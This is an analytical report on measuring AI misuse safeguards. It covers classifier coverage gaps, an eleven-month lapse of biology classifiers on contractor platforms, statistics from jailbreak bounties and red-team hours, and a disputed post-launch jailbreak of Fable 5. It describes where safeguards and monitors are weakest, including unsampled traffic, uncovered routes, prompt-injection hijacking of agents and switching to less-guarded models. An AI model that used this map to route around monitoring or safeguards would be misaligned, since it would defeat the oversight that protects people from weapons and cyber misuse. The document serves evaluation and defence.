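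Zero retention matters most when the harm is spread over many requests. Suppose a classifier finds a weak warning sign in 2% of an ordinary biologist's requests and in 20% of the requests of someone working towards a weapon (these figures are invented). Blocking every request with such a sign would stop too much legitimate work, and a single sign is weak evidence about the sender. But over 50 requests, the person working towards a weapon has a 90% chance of at least seven signs, while the biologist's chance is about one in 17,000. The calculation overstates how well counting signs works because it treats requests as independent, whereas a biologist who studies dangerous pathogens may produce warning signs every day.

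If the customer's agreement allowed it, a provider could count warning signs for each account and delete the conversations. But reviewers then couldn't read them to check whether a high count came from an attacker or from the pathogen specialist.

In 2026, Anthropic began moving towards 30-day retention for its most capable models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's risk report, gives two reasons. Cyberattacks and weapons projects can consist of requests that look harmless individually. Attackers also take over customers' accounts or API keys and use the model against the customers' own systems and staff. Anthropic says it has seen such attacks in production and caught several only by examining many requests over time. Customers who now have zero retention would have to give up that privacy to use these models, and the blogger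 expects some heavily regulated customers to leave.

Thirty days of logs is short for the main weapons pathway, which Anthropic expects to take weeks or months. If the 50 requests in the example are spread evenly over three months, the provider holds only about 17 at any time, and the chance that they include seven or more warning signs is about 4%. Lowering the threshold to three signs would raise that chance to about 69%, but would also flag roughly one ordinary biologist in 230. The provider could recover much of the lost detection by keeping its count of warning signs for longer than the text. Thirty days of logs is still far more useful than none, especially for an attack on a company's network that lasts a weekend.

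### Exemptions and weaker models

Some customers can't do their work with the classifiers on. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to share a version with reduced safeguards if other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and log retention, gave "equivalent levels of assurance". This equivalence is difficult to test because a classifier has a catch rate, at least on prepared prompts, but Anthropic's public report gives no comparable figure for its vetting. Testers could get one by submitting invented applicants, some with false credentials, and counting how many the company approves.

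Exemptions also vary in degree. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes a programme that gives qualifying security professionals access with reduced blocking classifiers. The programme used to have one level of access and now has three, for models including Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. A cyber classifier for Opus 5.5 can therefore have at least four settings, including the public one, and a catch rate measured on the public setting doesn't apply to the others.

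Someone else can reach the model through an exempted customer's software. Suppose the customer runs an agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, under its exemption and with broad access to the internet. An attacker might hijack the agent through text it reads online (a prompt injection) and direct it to weapons work. Anthropic rates serious help by this route as extremely unlikely. One of its arguments, according to ai.rud.is, is that people who want free computing already have a strong incentive to hijack agents on a large scale, yet no significant operation is known to have succeeded. That is reasonable evidence against large-scale hijacking, but weaker evidence about an attacker who needs to control only one exempted agent for a few weeks.

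Choosing another model is a simpler way to avoid a safeguard. In February 2026, Claude Sonnet 4 was still on sale and widely used under Anthropic's lighter protections. Anthropic listed real-time weapons classifiers only among its stronger protections. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes a user linked to a military research institute who wanted a grant application for making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. When Claude refused, the user used VPNs, which disguise a connection's origin, to query less restricted models.

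A weaker model with fewer safeguards may be no more dangerous a route than a stronger, better-protected one, because its answers are less useful. Leong also reports that Anthropic relied on this when it restricted some suspicious accounts to older models such as Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. An inventory of routes therefore has to record which models each route offers, how much each model could help an attacker, and which safeguards are on.

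In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the only misuse case involving Fable or Mythos-class models was an attempt to copy a model. Strong safeguards on the newest models may have driven attackers to other models. But the company may also have missed misuse of the newest models, and Fable 5 was public for less than three months of the period the cases cover. Since any of these could explain the result, it is very weak evidence that the safeguards on Fable 5 work.

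### Eleven months without the biology classifiers

Anthropic disclosed a large gap in coverage in *Risk Report: August 2026*. Developers pay contractors to produce training data by conversing with their models and rating the answers. Anthropic introduced biological-weapons classifiers in May 2025, but they covered none of the conversations on these contractors' platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated roughly 133 million exchanges. The Next Web, Clubic and ai.rud.is all take these figures from the report.

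Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the model rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors had vetted them, and many had no screening that could stop even a low-level attacker. According to The Next Web, Anthropic concedes in a footnote that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have been hired, for example as a red-teamer.

The internal setting that caused the gap also suppressed the alerts, so no reviewer received the traffic that the classifiers would have flagged. Clubic reports that Anthropic discovered the gap after the February risk report, but neither Clubic nor The Next Web explains how.

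In April 2026, the month the gap ended, an outsider alerted Anthropic to a separate failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and were using models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, with no classifiers blocking biology misuse. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of hearing about it, but the contractors had already had access for several weeks. Neither news account connects this tip to the discovery of the larger gap.

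Anthropic's later screening with Claude Sonnet 5 covered every message that people had sent during the eleven months and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | What staff read |
|---|---:|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | No reading reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30 red-teaming transcripts, chosen at random |
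| Everyone else | 62 | All |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of the conversations could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also concluded that it probably has more gaps of this kind than it had thought.

The argument from short conversations is weaker than it sounds, because someone could have collected the answers that the main weapons pathway requires over many brief conversations. The pathway requires dozens of answers, and the average contractor had about 2,660 exchanges. The screening would have caught openly harmful messages even in a short conversation, but a series of harmless-looking questions might have passed unless somebody examined each contractor's messages together.

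Red-teaming would also have been good cover for misuse, because a red-teamer's job is to ask for dangerous answers, but reviewers read only 30 of these transcripts. If the 30 came from the 378 that Sonnet 5 flagged, finding no problems in them would still be consistent with about 35 problem transcripts among the 378. Reading more might not help much, since a red-teamer and someone seeking to misuse the model can word a request the same way. A better check would compare each red-teamer's questions with the work the vendor had assigned.

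The red-teaming transcripts could also have served as seeded test requests, because Anthropic or its vendors should know which exercises asked for harmful biology. The share of those exercises' transcripts that Sonnet 5 flagged would be its recall, at least for red-teamers' requests. The news accounts give the number flagged but not the total number of harmful transcripts, so they don't show whether the screening caught most of them or only a small part.

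Anthropic's conclusion about harm is still probably correct. People who want to build biological weapons are rare, and Anthropic had not announced that the classifiers were off.

The review was possible only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts. If the same setting had affected customers with zero data retention, the company could have learned how long the classifiers were off but not what those customers had asked. Anthropic says it disclosed the failure partly to prompt other developers to look for similar gaps. In August, The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

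### Measuring coverage

The simplest measure is the share of routes where a safeguard is running. The result depends on how the developer groups the routes. If a model is available through an app, an API, three resellers and a contractor platform, and the safeguard runs on all but the contractor platform, it covers five of six routes, or 83%. If the developer counts the resellers as one route, the safeguard covers three of four, or 75%.

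Traffic coverage, the share of exchanges that the safeguard examines, avoids this problem but gives small routes very little weight. If Anthropic's models had handled 100 billion exchanges during the eleven months (an invented total), the contractors' 133 million would have been 0.13% of them, and the company could have reported 99.87% coverage throughout the failure.

A safeguard may also examine only a sample of the traffic on a route. Anthropic monitors its own employees' traffic this way, though mainly for misconduct by the model, such as sabotage, rather than misuse by people. According to ai.rud.is, one monitor examines 25% of potentially impactful actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other API traffic where the model uses tools, and 0.02% of everything else, though not always consistently. If someone had 50 suspicious exchanges, the chance of sampling at least one would be almost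 100% at the first rate, about 10% at the second and 1% at the third. The blogger adds that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher rating for misalignment risk all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that this system never reviews some activity, such as steps in which the model uses no tools. He would give every output at least a small random chance of review. That wouldn't catch much, but it would let the developer estimate what happens in the categories it thought safe to ignore.

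Testers measure consistency by sending the same prompts through each route and comparing the share that the safeguards block. A few prompts are enough to show that a classifier is switched off. If it normally blocks 95% of a certain type of prompt, the chance that three in a row get through while it is working is about one in 8,000. Smaller differences take more prompts to detect. If one route blocks 90% and another blocks 95%, testers would have to send about 430 prompts to each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

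A test prompt that the model itself refuses can't show whether the classifier is running. Testers need prompts that the model would answer and the classifier should block, or a record of which layer stopped each prompt. They also have to repeat the test often, because faults can be brief. According to ai.rud.is, a bug after Fable 5's launch weakened one deployment surface's defence against model copying for a few days, which a monthly test could easily have missed.

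Uptime is the share of time a classifier is running, but the effect of an outage depends on whether the system keeps answering. A classifier with 99.9% uptime is down for about nine hours a year. If the system returns errors during those hours, users lose the service and attackers gain nothing, but if it keeps answering, everyone on the route has a model without classifiers. In a footnote to its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic describes the second case as similar to, "although worse than", a period when a universal jailbreak is available, and expects such events to be rare. The company doesn't explain the ranking, but an obvious reason is that a jailbreak takes skill or luck to find and often makes the answers worse, while this kind of outage gives full answers to anyone who asks.

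The contractor gap began in the same month that Anthropic published this footnote. The company's jailbreak forecast covered only publicly known jailbreaks, so the gap did not count against it. A forecast of unprotected time on each route, whatever the cause, would have failed within a few months.

A developer can measure unprotected time by comparing the number of answers the model gave on each route with the number of decisions the classifier recorded. Any answer without a decision was unprotected, unless the customer had an approved exemption. The contractors' platforms handled 133 million exchanges over eleven months, or about 400,000 a day. If the developer logged every decision, including decisions to let a request through, the comparison would have shown roughly 400,000 answers and no decisions on the first day.

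The count of answers has to come from the servers that run the model. A count based on Anthropic's list of risky products would have omitted the contractors, because their platforms were not on it. A missing classifier decision should also raise an alarm by default, so that a setting that turns off the classifier can't turn off the comparison too.

### When the weakest route matters more than the average

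Suppose a classifier covers 99% of traffic and has 95% recall wherever it runs. Its average recall over all traffic is 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94%. An attacker who uses a route in the uncovered 1% has to get past the model's own refusals but no classifier.

The 94% is correct only if attackers spread themselves over the routes as ordinary users do. In general,

overall recall = Σ *aᵢrᵢ*,

where *aᵢ* is the share of harmful requests that arrive by route *i* and *rᵢ* is the recall there. If 10% of harmful requests arrive by the uncovered route, overall recall is 85.5%. At 50% it is 47.5%. The developer knows how its total traffic divides between routes, but it doesn't know how the harmful part divides, and an attacker who learns of a gap can change that overnight.

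Attackers can't use every gap, though, because getting onto a route also takes effort. To collect *n* answers by a given route, an attacker spends

*A* + *ne*,

where *A* is the effort of gaining access and *e* is the effort of evading the safeguards for each answer. Suppose the public app takes no effort to join but an hour of evasion per answer, while a contractor's job takes 30 hours to get and no evasion afterwards. Somebody who needs ten answers will use the app, at a cost of ten hours instead of 30. Somebody who needs 50 will take the job, because the app would cost 50 hours.

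If the developer now improves the app's classifier until each answer takes five hours, 50 answers through the app will take 250 hours. The attacker's fastest option is still the job, which takes 30 hours. The developer's average recall has gone up, but the improvement hasn't slowed this attacker. Screening contractors better or turning on their classifiers would have made the attack take longer.

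Attackers also have to know that a gap exists, and a contractor might never test whether the classifiers are on. But a gap that stays open for months is still a risk, because one person who notices it can tell others. Zvi suspects that people who claim to have beaten the classifiers have often avoided them rather than found a jailbreak that works against them.

For common and less serious misuse, the average across routes is usually the better guide. If 1,000 requests for help with scams were spread over the routes in the same way as ordinary traffic, turning on the classifier for the uncovered 1% would stop nine or ten more of them. Raising recall from 95% to 97% on the other routes would stop about 20 more, so the developer should improve the classifier first. For a biological weapon, one person who gets 50 answers can matter more than all the requests the safeguards blocked, and that person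 has weeks to look for another way in. The relevant figure is then the effort needed on the easiest route an attacker can reach.

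## What do red-team hours and bug bounties show about the effort needed to break the safeguards?

An attacker has to break the safeguards on any route where they are running. Developers estimate how much work this takes by paying people to try, and they publish the hours spent, the attempts made and the jailbreaks found. These figures come closest to measuring *E*(*r*), the evasion time in the uplift model. How useful they are depends on who made the attempts, which system they attacked, and what counted as a success.

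### How a jailbreak bounty works

Anthropic ran its first large jailbreak bounty on the prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues report that about 800 people applied through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and Anthropic invited 405 of them based on available time, red-teaming experience and "demonstrated ethical judgment". The group included professors, professional red-teamers and newcomers. The researchers estimate that 183 took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked at least three.

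Participants received a description of the system and ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and had to find one method that would get the system to answer all ten. To grade the answers, the researchers put the same questions to a model without safeguards and made a checklist of the details its answers had in common. Another model scored each submission against the checklist. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the average answer from the model without safeguards. Payment rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000 per report. During most of the programme, participants could try once more after learning which answers had passed.

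None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six with at least half the detail the unguarded model gave, and no report answered more than five in as much detail as that model.

The researchers estimated the hours behind this result. They divided the usage logs into time slots, counted the slots in which each participant was active, and calibrated the totals against hours that participants reported in paid surveys. This gave 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The researchers warn that the estimate could be too high because people may overstate their own hours.

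### What participants found

Anthropic then opened a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four answered all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and they averaged 50.

The 50-hour average covers only the people who succeeded. If the other 335 people had spent ten hours each (an invented figure), the group would have spent about 3,550 hours on four jailbreaks, or almost 890 hours per jailbreak. Predicting how often a crowd of attackers will produce a jailbreak requires the total hours, including those spent by people who failed.

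The challenge also showed that some answers still take effort after an attacker has a universal jailbreak. Even after answering seven questions, each of the four needed at least three more hours for the last one. The sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. If an attacker spent 50 hours on the first eight answers and three hours on each of another 42, the campaign would take 176 hours. That estimate may be too high if the last question was a hard one, but a real attacker would also have no grader to confirm which answers were right.

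Successful jailbreaks often make the model's answers worse. In the public challenge, the answers that passed scored on average about 69% as much as the unguarded model's. The rules explain part of this gap, because participants moved on as soon as they passed. On one question, their answers scored slightly higher than the unguarded model's. Cunningham and colleagues provide cleaner evidence by testing Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test, under two different jailbreaks. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. Guessing would score about 25%, so the first jailbreak left about half of the model's advantage over guessing and the second left about a seventh. A novice would have trouble telling the wrong answers from the right ones.

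Cunningham and colleagues also report how many high-risk jailbreaks (those that got more than five of eight questions answered) bounty participants found in each of four classifier systems.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Of these, answered all eight | Time to find |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the four |
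| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the one |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average for the five |
| Production system with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours |

The rate of high-risk jailbreaks per attempt fell by almost three quarters from the first system to the last, but the counts are small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The production system is probably harder to break, but this comparison alone doesn't establish that.

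The researchers also changed the rules after the second campaign. They replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their checklists, for practice, which makes success easier. They raised the top reward to $35,000 and cut the pay for attacks that answered fewer questions, which gives people less reason to submit them. The differences between the early and late campaigns therefore reflect changes in both the systems and the rules.

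For Fable 5, Anthropic added safeguards against cyber misuse and again invited outsiders to attack them before release. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports that a public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two that worked on specific tasks, which Anthropic described as simpler and more dual-use. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions produced no jailbreaks. Anthropic concluded that breaking these safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

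The public bounty averaged 100 attempts an hour, and the campaign against the production system in the table averaged 114. Scripts probably sent many of these attempts. A script can send thousands without anyone having a new idea, so the number of attempts is a poor measure of effort.

### Hours spent by experts

The AI Security Institute also tested the launch version of Fable 5, and its experts got further than the bounty participants. In about two days, they extended their single-question jailbreak to harmful multi-step tasks, though not to a complete long attack. The Hacker News describes this as progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. The institute cautioned that the time this took is "not a measure of the relative robustness" of the safeguards, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to a new kind of task. The result still shows that a thousand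 hours of work by bounty participants can miss what a few specialists find in days.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) contains the institute's earlier measurements. It had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but the time its experts needed varied enormously:

| Comparison | Easier to break | Harder to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
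| One model, different kinds of request | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
| Open-weight model and well-defended closed model | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so users can remove its safeguards. In the first comparison, a publicly known method got the older system to comply with 98% of harmful requests. The newer system required a new method, which got it to comply with 89%.

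Each time in the table comes from a single search by one team, and luck affects how long a search takes. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference between ten minutes and seven hours. If the two systems were equally hard to break, and the chance of success were constant from minute to minute, the second search would take at least 42 times as long as the first only about 2% of the time.

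The institute attributes the variation mainly to how much work companies put into their safeguards. In data from a public competition on attacking AI agents, general capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will resist attackers better, or that hours measured for biology apply to cybersecurity.

### What a thousand hours without success can support

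The rule of three, which gave the upper limit for missed requests in a clean sample, also applies to hours. If people find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate and 1,000 hours of red-teaming turn up none, we can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than three per 1,000 hours. At that rate, outsiders of equal skill who spend 10,000 hours a month attacking the released model would find about 30 universal jailbreaks a month. The true number may well be zero, but 1,000 hours of testing are too few to distinguish zero from 30.

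Anthropic's jailbreak forecast can be used to estimate how many hours a bounty would need to run without a success. The lower end of its range is one day in ten, or three days a month. If each jailbreak took three days to fix, that would allow about one new public jailbreak a month. If outsiders spent 10,000 hours a month looking for jailbreaks and published every one they found, the bounty would need 30,000 such hours to rule out a higher rate.

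The calculation also treats all hours as equal. If specialists spent only ten of the 1,000 hours and the other participants had no realistic chance of success, the result would exclude only rates above three jailbreaks per ten specialist hours. Something similar happened with the two-stage cascade. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts without finding a jailbreak that answered all eight questions, but Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

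How the hours are divided between people also matters. A thousand hours could be 20 people working for 50 hours each or 1,000 people working for one. In the public challenge, nobody answered all eight questions in less than 33 hours. A thousand people who each gave up after an hour would therefore all have failed, whether one person would have needed 34 hours to break the safeguards or 3,000. Alongside the total, a developer could publish how many participants spent more than 10, 30 and 100 hours.

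Some features of bounties make them harsher tests of safeguards than real use, so a bounty in which nobody breaks the safeguards is stronger evidence that they work. Sharma and colleagues told participants which answers had passed, whereas a novice making a weapon would have to judge the answers without help. Participants also knew how the system worked, and they could presumably continue after hundreds of blocked requests, when an ordinary customer would risk losing their account.

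### When a bounty becomes a field metric

A bug bounty that ends before release is a test, however many people take part, but one that runs continuously on the production system with enough active participants provides a field metric.

Testing has to run continuously because attackers and classifiers both change after release. Hours spent on an earlier version provide only indirect evidence about the current one, so a developer should report hours separately for each version.

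The production system matters because classifiers can fail for reasons unrelated to their training. Cunningham and colleagues found during development and red-teaming that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure can work as effective jailbreaks. In their later campaigns, participants reached the guarded model through a special name set up for the bounty, so they didn't have to pay for access. Free access attracts more participants, but the bounty might miss faults on the route that customers use.

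Participation matters because a bounty that nobody works on also produces no reports. Suppose that participants would find a universal jailbreak every 500 hours of work on average if the safeguards were weak, and every 20,000 hours if they were strong. If participants spend 3,000 hours in a quarter, the chance of no reports is about 86% with strong safeguards and 0.25% with weak ones. The likelihood ratio is almost 350, so a quarter without reports is excellent evidence that the safeguards are strong. If participants spend only 100 hours, the chances are 99.5% and 82%, and the ratio falls to 1.2. If a developer announces a quarter without reports but doesn't give the hours, outsiders can't tell how much evidence it provides.

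Anthropic said in May 2025 that it might raise payments or recruit more widely if too few red-teamers were active. It also planned to run its offline monitors on bounty traffic. Participants who submit a successful jailbreak identify conversations in which the real-time classifiers failed, so the company can calculate what share of those conversations the monitors catch. However, participants who aren't hiding from a monitor may be easier to catch than criminals.

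### What the price of a jailbreak shows

Anthropic's 2025 bounty paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for a jailbreak, depending on its quality and how universally it worked. The company calculated that a skilled red-teamer who found a top-quality jailbreak in 50 hours would earn $520 an hour. The argument is that skilled people will look for jailbreaks for that much money and report them, so if nobody claims the reward, such jailbreaks must be hard to find.

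But only those who succeed earn $520 an hour. The first bounty paid $95,000, including almost $3,000 for surveys, for an estimated 4,720 hours of work, or about $20 an hour. Someone who thinks they have a one-in-ten chance of winning $26,000 after 50 hours can expect $52 an hour, and many security professionals can earn more elsewhere. An unclaimed reward may therefore mean that the most able people decided not to try. If people who could earn $100 an hour elsewhere kept trying, an unclaimed $26,000 would suggest that a universal jailbreak takes them more than 260 hours on average.

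Black-market prices can help check this argument. If universal jailbreaks sold for $100,000, they would have to be scarce, because competition between sellers would otherwise push the price down. But a price that high would also give finders a strong reason to sell them in secret, a problem Anthropic plans to watch for, so a bounty program that received few reports would be weaker evidence that jailbreaks are hard to find.

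A low price for working jailbreaks would be worse news. Anyone who bought one for $2,000 could submit it to Anthropic for up to 13 times as much. If buyers and sellers didn't do this, either they couldn't enter the bounty or they didn't trust it to pay, and jailbreaks would be plentiful enough to sell cheaply. Investigators would first have to check that the jailbreaks worked, because sellers can easily advertise fakes.

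As long as finders can claim the bounty, it sets a rough minimum price for a secret jailbreak. The novice in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues has less than $30,000 for the whole project, so a jailbreak that costs $26,000 or more would take nearly all of it. Anthropic adds that a seller who wants to keep a jailbreak secret has to choose buyers who won't report it, and that each buyer risks detection. These arguments are reasonable for a lone novice but much less reassuring for a well-funded group, which could pay for exclusive access.

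### Who takes part, what they are asked and who judges

One objection to bounties is that the participants aren't the people who matter. Anthropic selected the first group partly for ethical judgment, which excludes criminals. Participants need to be as skilled as the best outsider who might publish or sell a jailbreak, because the novices in the main weapons pathway use jailbreaks that someone else has published. Results from the AI Security Institute suggest that a typical bounty crowd isn't that skilled. The usual reply to the objection, that most participants are at least as skilled as a novice, therefore doesn't answer it.

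Another objection is that eight or ten questions are too few. Participants can tailor a method to those questions, and the subject may differ from the one the safeguards have to cover. The public challenge asked about chemical weapons, for example, while the classifiers that Anthropic deployed in May 2025 covered biological ones. A method that works on all eight questions might fail on a ninth, which would make the safeguards look weaker than they are. Or one unusually hard question might block an otherwise universal jailbreak, which would make them look stronger. A developer can reduce both problems by testing each successful method on additional questions that participants have never seen.

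Confidentiality is harder to resolve. If a bounty forbids participants from publishing what they find, researchers who want public credit may stay away. Some announce their claims in public. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that one hacker did so soon after Fable 5's launch, though Anthropic disputes that it was a real jailbreak. Developers have a good reason to keep methods secret, since a published method could help someone build a weapon, but they can safely publish how many reports they received, how many they rejected and on what grounds.

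The result of a red-team exercise can depend on the grounds for rejecting reported breaks. Testers from the company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and found no universal jailbreak, but they reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that all 11 relied on help that its policy allows. Four of them produced a working exploit, after a second, less capable model had supplied the crucial steps. Anthropic counts none of these as a safeguard failure, and it expects that weaker models could produce comparable results without Fable 5.1. Counting working exploits instead would give four in about 74 hours, or one every 18 or 19 hours. The testers could settle much of this disagreement by attempting the four tasks with the weaker model alone.

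In its summary for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. It rates severity by how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can obtain it. Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak ranks high on all four, so a universal jailbreak that only one skilled team could find might receive a lower rating. The summary would also still be true if such a team had one and kept it secret.

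## What does a jailbreak published after launch prove?

Once a model is on sale, anyone can attack it, and some people announce a jailbreak within days. These announcements are about the live system rather than a test version, but usually nobody independent has checked them. In June 2026, a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 led the US government to restrict the model, although Anthropic and several outside experts thought the report showed very little. The two sides disagreed more about how much the model's behavior mattered than about what it had done.

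### Fable 5 from June 9 to July 1

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, after bounty participants had failed to find a universal jailbreak. Soon afterwards, someone who publishes jailbreaks under the name Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" the model. According to SecurityWeek, the claim covered cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, and the evidence included screenshots. Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It said the method had worn down the model's own refusals but had not defeated the separate classifiers, and that the first of these is a familiar weakness of language models. It also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had gotten dangerous content past its safeguards.

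Researchers at Amazon had meanwhile found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of their report, and on June 12 it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls the government's ban the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model.

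Anthropic names only the Amazon report as the cause, while CyberScoop writes that claims by Amazon and another researcher both alarmed officials. Descriptions of the jailbreak differed much more. Officials attributed it to a "highly credible trusted partner", and Anthropic called it "narrow" and "non-universal".

Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and said the company wasn't paying her. In the account Willison quotes on his weblog, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused one request about this code but complied with another, and the researchers needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) also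 quotes Alex Stamos, another security expert, who had spoken with technical staff on the case and said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tested on the exploit could reproduce the demonstration, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which US government researchers also tested. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

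Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure is good evidence that the classifier works against that technique, but it doesn't show how the classifier handles variations an attacker might try next. Anthropic also did not say how many attempts it made or how much it varied them.

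By September, Anthropic had changed its policy to let every user of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, according to the model's system card. It did not extend this to compiled programs, because it considers searching them more typical of attackers. Much of what the Amazon researchers got from Fable 5 would therefore be allowed on Fable 5.1. The number of reported jailbreaks depends partly on how much a developer forbids. When Anthropic widened Fable 5's safety margin, it also increased the number of harmless behaviours that someone could unlock and call a jailbreak.

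### Which claim does the jailbreak contradict?

Anthropic said at launch that it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks. Its claim was that Fable 5 gives attackers no unique offensive capability. Critics still took the events as a plain failure. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, Schneier (2026) described the guardrails as meant to ensure that nobody could use the model to create cyberattacks, and wrote that "that restriction was bypassed within days". He would be right if Anthropic had promised that no one could ever get past the safeguards.

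The critics still have a point. Fable 5's classifiers were supposed to block the behaviour in Amazon's report, and they didn't. Anthropic accepts this, and describes the result as a borderline case inside the safety margin. The same finding can therefore contradict one claim about the safeguards while leaving others intact:

| Claim | What would contradict it | Did Amazon's finding do so? |
|---|---|---|
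| The safeguards always block this behaviour | One genuine bypass | Yes |
| The safeguards block 99% of requests for it | A success rate clearly above 1% over many varied requests | Unknown without the number of attempts |
| No universal jailbreak is available | One method that works on most harmful requests in the area | No |
| The model gives attackers nothing that weaker models don't | Harmful help that weaker models can't give | No, on the examples compared |
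| Risk from a stated misuse pathway is below a stated level | A bypass that supplies enough of what this pathway requires | No |

The last two rows matter most for a safeguard claim. They also show why a narrow jailbreak can still be serious. A method that unlocks a single answer helps little with the main weapons pathway, but in cybersecurity one answer could be enough if it revealed a serious unknown flaw in software that millions of computers run.

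How much a public jailbreak should lower confidence also depends on what the developer predicted. Anthropic expects many minor jailbreaks of its models and some narrow harmful ones. A minor jailbreak is then almost certain to appear whether the safeguards are strong or weak, so finding one is barely evidence either way. But a prediction this vague is hard to contradict. If Anthropic had forecast no more than three narrow harmful jailbreaks in the first six months, a fourth in that period would have contradicted the forecast.

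### What to check before a post counts as evidence

A screenshot may not show an answer from the model named in the post. Flagged requests to Fable 5 fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, so a session can contain answers from the weaker model. This could explain why Anthropic said that some of the posted answers weren't Fable 5's, though its reported reply doesn't give the reason. The developer can determine from its records which model answered. For an outsider, a complete session log, including any notice of a fallback, is much better evidence than a screenshot of the answer.

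The result must also be reproducible. If a method works once in 200 attempts, someone with a script can produce an impressive screenshot in an evening. If independent testers try the method 20 times and fail every time, they can rule out a success rate above about 14%, but they would need about 300 straight failures to rule out one above 1%. They should also record which product they tested and when, because a later failure may only mean that the developer has fixed the flaw.

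Testers can measure a jailbreak's breadth by trying it on harmful requests that its inventor has never seen. If it works on the inventor's four examples but on none of 30 new requests, it is narrow, even if the examples look alarming. Testers should try it on long tasks as well as single questions, as the AI Security Institute did with its jailbreak of Fable 5.

The quality of the answers is harder for outsiders to judge, because it requires a comparison with the same model without safeguards. Usually only the developer and its partners have that version. Amazon's researchers were unusually well placed because they could give the same code to Fable 5 and to Mythos. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the safety organisation FAR.AI, recommends that companies publish test results both with and without safeguards. The recommendation is for safety reports in general, but such results would also give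 outsiders a standard for judging a jailbroken answer.

The last comparison is with what an attacker could get elsewhere. Anthropic's test of weaker models is the right kind of check, but its published results cover only the flaws in Amazon's report. Some of these were already known, and researchers had planted others. Weaker models can find them, which shows that these flaws are easy to find but not that the technique would fail on harder ones.

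A more direct test would be to apply the technique to Fable 5 on 50 vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't. If Fable 5 found none, the technique would have exposed little or nothing of Mythos 5's stronger capability. If it found 30, the jailbreak would be serious even though every example in the original report was trivial. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level capability, but it has not published a result of this kind.

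### Public claims about other models

When Claude Opus 4.5 launched in late 2025, Pliny posted a jailbreak for it too. Zvi links to the post in *Claude Opus 4.5*, but linking to it doesn't test the method, so the claim that the jailbreak works rests on Pliny's own evidence.

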